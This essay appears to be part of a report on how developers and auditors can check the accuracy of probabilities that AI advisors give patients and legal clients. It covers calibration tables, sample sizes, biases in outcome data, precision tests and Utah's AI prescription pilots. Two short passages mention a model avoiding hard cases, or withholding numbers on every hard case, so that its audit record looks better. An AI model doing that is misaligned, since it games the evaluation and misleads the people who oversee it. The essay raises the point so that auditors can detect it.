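A model that has no calculator and no good estimate should be able to withhold a number. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, argues that false statements aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. For outcome probabilities, the developer has to distinguish uncertainty about the probability from uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose the model can withhold a number and take a fixed penalty of 0.2 instead of the Brier penalty. It will then withhold whenever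 its expected Brier penalty, $p(1-p)$, is greater than 0.2, which is the case for probabilities between about 28% and 72%. It would refuse to tell the patient that her treatment has a 70% chance of working, even with thousands of trial results to support the number.

The reward should depend on the evidence instead. A developer could take files from old lawsuits and remove essential documents from some of them, much as Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs from their training questions. When the file was complete, the model would give a probability and receive a Brier score. When it was incomplete, the model would earn a reward for naming what was missing, as legal aid officials do when they label a case "unclear". The model would also need to receive a penalty for withholding a probability when the file was complete, or it might learn to avoid every hard case.

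Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should state that with 100% confidence or give a speculative answer with confidence near 0%. For advice, stating that it lacks the information is clearly better. A client who reads "You'll win (confidence: 2%)" could easily conclude that she has a 2% chance of winning, when the 2% meant that the answer was little more than a guess.

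Even when the file is complete, the model may not be able to use it to make good forecasts. The developer can check by testing the model on lawsuits left out of its training data. If the model's Brier score for a type of lawsuit is no better than the base rate's, the model should give clients the base rate and say that it is the base rate. If there is no sensible base rate either, it should give no number.

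## Auditing the probabilities an AI advisor gives

An AI can do well in its developer's tests and still give bad probabilities to the public, whose questions may differ from the test questions. To check for this, someone has to audit the AI by comparing the probabilities it gave the public with what happened. The auditor could work for the developer, a regulator or a university.

Before anyone knows the outcomes, the auditor records each forecast's stated probability, full question, date and exact model version. The version is easy to get wrong. When Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, requested Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, the service supplied Gemini 3.6 Flash under the old name. The record also needs a precise event and a deadline, such as "pain at least halved within three months", or people will argue later about whether the treatment "worked". It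 should include questions on which the AI gave no number, because an AI could otherwise improve its record by avoiding hard cases.

Auditors can save time by testing a model on old cases, but the records of those cases can contain clues to the outcome, which make the model look better than it is. Fezzi asked four models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. Three quarters of the trials did. The trial records listed the number of patients enrolled. For a trial that stopped early, this is the number who had joined by then, though it is easy to mistake for part of the trial's plan. A low figure therefore suggests the trial was cut short. Ranking the trials by actual enrollment as a share of planned enrollment, without using any AI, gave an AUROC of 0.755.

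The models also recognized many of the trials. Given a description without the title, they produced the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them, depending on the model. With enrollment removed, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.84 on the 675 trials, but only 0.65 on 136 others whose outcomes became final after its training data ended. Those 136 may have been harder to predict, but the drop is large. An auditor who uses decided lawsuits therefore needs recent or private ones, as a developer does for training, and should remove every document written after the forecast date.

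### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Once the outcomes are known, the auditor groups the forecasts by stated probability. This table uses invented figures for 1,000 forecasts of whether a treatment would work.

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Treatment worked | Observed rate | Usual range if the stated chance is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 11 | 11% | 4–16% |
| 30% | 200 | 66 | 33% | 24–36% |
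| 50% | 200 | 98 | 49% | 43–57% |
| 70% | 300 | 201 | 67% | 65–75% |
| 90% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 86–94% |

Only the "90%" forecasts are clearly wrong. The AI's average forecast was 56% and the treatment worked for 53% of patients, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have missed the problem. The average gap across the 1,000 forecasts, 4.2 points, also understates the 12-point error in the "90%" forecasts. The developer could adjust those forecasts, then check the correction on new cases.

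The auditor also checks discrimination. The AUROC here is 0.73, and the Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving every patient the base rate of 53%. So these forecasts are useful despite the error in the highest probabilities. Fezzi found a higher AUROC, 0.77, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when it was given the full trial records. But the model answered 0% or 100% for 85% of trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.185 for a constant forecast at the completion rate.

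### How many cases an audit needs

If an AI uses many different percentages, the auditor has to group them into bands, such as 60% to 69%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which tests models' confidence in their answers, uses ten bands, and some of its charts omit bands with fewer than 20 or 25 answers. That minimum is sensible for a chart but far too low for a precise check, because with 25 forecasts of 70%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

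The number of resolved cases needed to check a stated probability $p$ to within a margin $d$, at 95% confidence, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Checking a claim of 70% to within 5 points takes 323 cases in which the AI said "70%". Each row of the table needs its own cases, so checking every row this closely would take about 1,300.

A margin of 5 percentage points is useless for a side effect with a stated chance of 1%. Checking that claim to within half a point takes about 1,521 patients, only about 15 of whom would have the side effect, and the auditor still couldn't tell a true risk of 0.6% from one of 1.4%. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, a margin of half the risk requires more than 15,000 patients. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 patients who had the outcome,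 and ideally 200 or more. At a rate of 1%, that requires following 10,000 to 20,000 people. For rare side effects, an auditor will often do better to check whether the AI correctly quoted the rate from a large trial.

Probabilities for unusual lawsuits are harder to audit, because there is no study to quote. If 12 clients a year bring a certain kind of claim and the AI gives each of them a 70% chance, collecting 323 results will take 27 years. After 30 results the margin is still 16 points, so the auditor can't tell whether the true chance is above 55%, the level at which the client described earlier should refuse her settlement offer. The auditor can pool her claim with more common ones, but a good result would then show only that the AI forecasts lawsuits well in general.

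Medical researchers often work with too few cases. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, assuming that the model's probabilities were exactly right. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, the studies' estimates of the true rate still ranged from about 60% to 100%. A common rule of thumb for drawing calibration curves is to have at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that even this can be too few, and Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the required sample size separately for each model.

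A small audit that finds no error is weak evidence of accuracy. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that neither a low calibration error nor a passed audit establishes that a model is safe for high-stakes use.

### Outcomes that mislead

More cases won't help if the known outcomes are unrepresentative. Most lawsuits settle, and the ones that reach trial aren't a random sample. Imagine that an AI gives 1,000 clients a 70% chance of winning at trial. In truth, 600 of them have an 80% chance and 400 have a 55% chance, so 70% is right on average. Defendants settle 90% of the strong cases and 60% of the weaker ones. That leaves 60 strong cases and 160 weaker ones, and the clients win

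$$0.8 \times 60 + 0.55 \times 160 = 136$$

of the 220 trials, or 62%. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the AI was overconfident. The trial results alone can't rule out much, because if every settled case would have lost, the true rate would be 14%, and if every one would have won, it would be 92%.

One remedy is to audit the AI's probabilities for events that happen before most cases settle, such as whether the judge lets the claim go forward. Experienced lawyers could also read a sample of settled files, without seeing the AI's number, and estimate who would have won. Their estimates would be weaker evidence, given how badly lawyers judged their own cases, though they may be more objective about somebody else's.

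Treatment can make correct forecasts look too high. If an AI correctly tells 1,000 patients that they have a 20% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years without treatment, 800 of them may start taking a drug. If the drug cuts their risk by a quarter, about 160 of the 1,000 patients will have a heart attack or stroke instead of 200. The warning did some good, but an auditor who ignored the drug would wrongly conclude that the AI had overestimated the risk. The AI should say whether its number assumes treatment, and the auditor should record who was treated. Checking the forecasts only against the 200 patients who declined the drug isn't a full solution, because they may differ from the rest in ways that affect their risk.

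Changes in medical care can also make old audits out of date. The covid-19 model that Riley and colleagues used in their simulation had done well on 8,239 London patients, but they write that researchers need to check it again now that vaccines and other interventions are available.

If an auditor relies on users to report their results, the replies may not represent all users. Suppose a treatment works for 700 of 1,000 patients, as the AI predicted, but 40% of the disappointed patients report back and only 20% of the satisfied ones do. The auditor would hear of 120 failures and 140 successes, a success rate of 54%. Court and hospital records avoid this bias when the auditor can get them. Otherwise, choosing a few hundred users at random and following up with nearly all of them is better than collecting thousands of voluntary replies.

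Fezzi's sample has a similar limitation. Including only trials with posted results guaranteed a known outcome for each one but excluded trials whose results were never reported.

### Errors that the average hides

An AI can be right on average because it is too optimistic about some people and too pessimistic about others. In an invented example, an AI told each of 1,000 patients that a treatment had a 70% chance of working.

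| Patients | Number | Treatment worked | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 800 | 592 | 74% |
| 75 and over | 200 | 108 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The overall result is perfect, but the older patients heard a probability 16 points too high. To find such errors, the auditor makes a separate table for each group. This takes many more cases, because checking a claim of 70% to within 5 points requires 323 cases from each group.

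A simpler test is to add up the AI's probabilities for a group and compare the total with the number of successes. If its forecasts for 150 older patients add up to 96 successes but only 75 occur, they are too high for that group, since luck would rarely bring the count below 84. This test can miss errors that cancel out, such as high forecasts that are too high and low forecasts that are too low.

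An auditor who tests many groups may also find false problems. With 20 separate groups and a perfectly calibrated AI, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will fall outside its 95% range by luck. The auditor should choose the main groups before looking at the results, and check any surprising failure on new cases.

Age and sex are obvious groups to check, but checking people unlike those in the AI's training data may matter more. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that models gave the same numerical confidence for a patient from an unfamiliar setting as for a textbook case. Lange was referring to confidence in recommendations, but outcome probabilities could easily have the same fault. Problems can also appear after launch. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning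 malnutrition prediction model* examined whether the calibration of a model already in use at Mount Sinai's hospitals had changed for particular groups of patients.

### Testing for false precision

An auditor can test whether an AI's "68%" is too precise by rounding all its forecasts to the nearest 10% and recalculating the Brier score. If the score gets worse, the extra detail contained information. Otherwise, the AI may as well give "70%".

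Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran this test on 888,328 forecasts of world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers who answered 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The researchers divided the scale into seven, three or two equal parts, roughly as a set of probability words would, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its part. With seven parts, for example, a forecast of 60% became 64%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score that resulted.

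| Parts of the scale | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.5% | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 5.9% | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two | 15.0% | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high.

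Friedman and colleagues conclude that vague language consistently sacrifices accuracy. Rounding forecasts to two or three levels clearly does, but ordinary forecasters lost very little accuracy with seven levels. Their average loss of 1.9% could be due to chance, though their median loss of 1.2% could not. Rounding also slightly improved the median score for forecasts near 0% and 100%, probably because many of those were too extreme. The strongest result is that better forecasters lost more accuracy from rounding. Education and numeracy hardly predicted who benefited from precision, but an hour of training in probability did.

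The result applies to AI advice only if the AI can tell likely cases from unlikely ones, because precision adds nothing to a forecast that is no better than the base rate. The AI would also have to keep that ability over longer periods, since the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, while a saver wants a forecast for thirty years. And the questions would need to be as clearly defined as the tournament's, which judges could settle with a yes or no. An AI might meet these conditions for complications after common operations but not for lawsuits, so the auditor should run the test separately for each kind of question.

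The auditor should correct any overconfidence before rounding. A model that answers only 0% or 100%, and is wrong more than one time in eight, gets a better Brier score if the auditor changes its answers to 25% and 75%. The score improves because the forecasts are less extreme, so the improvement doesn't show how much detail they can support.

Small audits can't detect small gains from precision. Even if an AI's forecasts near 70% were exactly right to the last percentage point, rounding them to the nearest 10% would raise the Brier score by only about 0.0008. An auditor would need nearly 4,000 cases to have an even chance of distinguishing that difference from luck. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a related test, which changes the forecasts by increasing amounts until the score becomes significantly worse. Until an AI passes such a test, rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% is a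 reasonable default for probabilities in the middle of the scale. Rounding rare risks this way would be a mistake, because "1%" would become "0%".

### Checking what users hear

An AI advisor can estimate a probability accurately and still mislead users by how it words the estimate. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favorable. An auditor can look for similar gaps by giving an AI the same case in two separate conversations, asking for words in one and a percentage in the other. She can then show the worded answer to ordinary users and ask what percentage they think it means. If the AI's number is 30% and users typically say 60%, the wording is misleading, even if the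 AI uses it consistently.

Next, the auditor can check whether irrelevant changes to a question affect the number. Jackson and colleagues found that an anxious tone changed how models translated probability words, and it might affect forecasts too. The auditor first asks the same question several times to measure how much the AI's answers vary on their own. The auditor then writes each case in several ways, such as calmly, anxiously and in the third person, and keeps the facts identical. An anxious version shouldn't add a sleepless night, for example, because that could be a symptom. Fezzi measured the variation between repeated answers with five extra runs on 150 trials, but the prompts in that study varied the information given to the models, not the tone.

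Some checks can be done without knowing the outcomes. The chance that a treatment will work and the chance that it won't should add up to 100%, and the chance of a heart attack within five years can't be higher than the chance within ten. An AI that fails such a check has given at least one wrong probability, but passing doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate.

The most important check is whether users decide better. Researchers could extend the experiment on past lawsuits outlined earlier by asking participants whether they would accept a settlement offer after seeing advice in words, in numbers or in both, or no advice at all. They would judge each decision by the best available estimate of the client's chances, not by who won. If that estimate is 50% and the break-even point is 55%, accepting the offer is the right choice even if the client would have won at trial.

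### What developers and regulators check now

OpenAI's published tests of its Model Spec measure how well a model follows the document's rules, not whether its probabilities are accurate. Guo and Wolfe describe 596 prompts that cover 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking grades a model's answer to each prompt from 1 to 7 for how well it follows the rules, and 6 or 7 counts as a pass. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87% of the time. The grading doesn't use outcomes, such as what later happens to a patient or a lawsuit. A model could therefore pass by giving a percentage when a user asked for one, even if events to which it gave 80% happened half the time.

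Utah's medical pilots come closer to an audit, because they loosen supervision as evidence builds up. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

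In another Utah pilot, an AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, followed by monthly random samples. The first target is demanding, since an AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would have only about a 3% chance of meeting it. But 250 cases are too few to find rare dangers, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions has a 78% chance of not appearing among them.

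Physicians' agreement with an AI also doesn't show that patients benefited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians in a third pilot agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, and that the figure rose to 97% when a second physician's opinion could count instead. So some of the apparent errors were disagreements between doctors. About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

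A regulator could adapt these stages to probabilities. At first, the AI would record its forecasts without showing them, so they couldn't influence a patient's treatment or a client's decision to settle. Once enough outcomes were known for a type of question and the forecasts had done well, doctors or lawyers could see the numbers and pass them on. In the last stage, users would see them directly, while auditors kept following a random sample. Forecasts of heart risk might reach that stage years before forecasts about lawsuits, and some kinds of lawsuit forecast might never reach it. Outside auditors would need access to the records, and Utah has already arranged this for Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company share patient data with auditors the state has vetted, if it removes patients'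 identities.

These stages are slow, and developers replace models often. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to using models to label data, recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases, rerunning it whenever the model or its settings change, and going back to the old version if reliability falls noticeably. An auditor could similarly test each new model on a few thousand forecasting questions with known outcomes and get a first result within a day. The set would need regular additions, because a newer model's training data may include the outcomes of the old cases.
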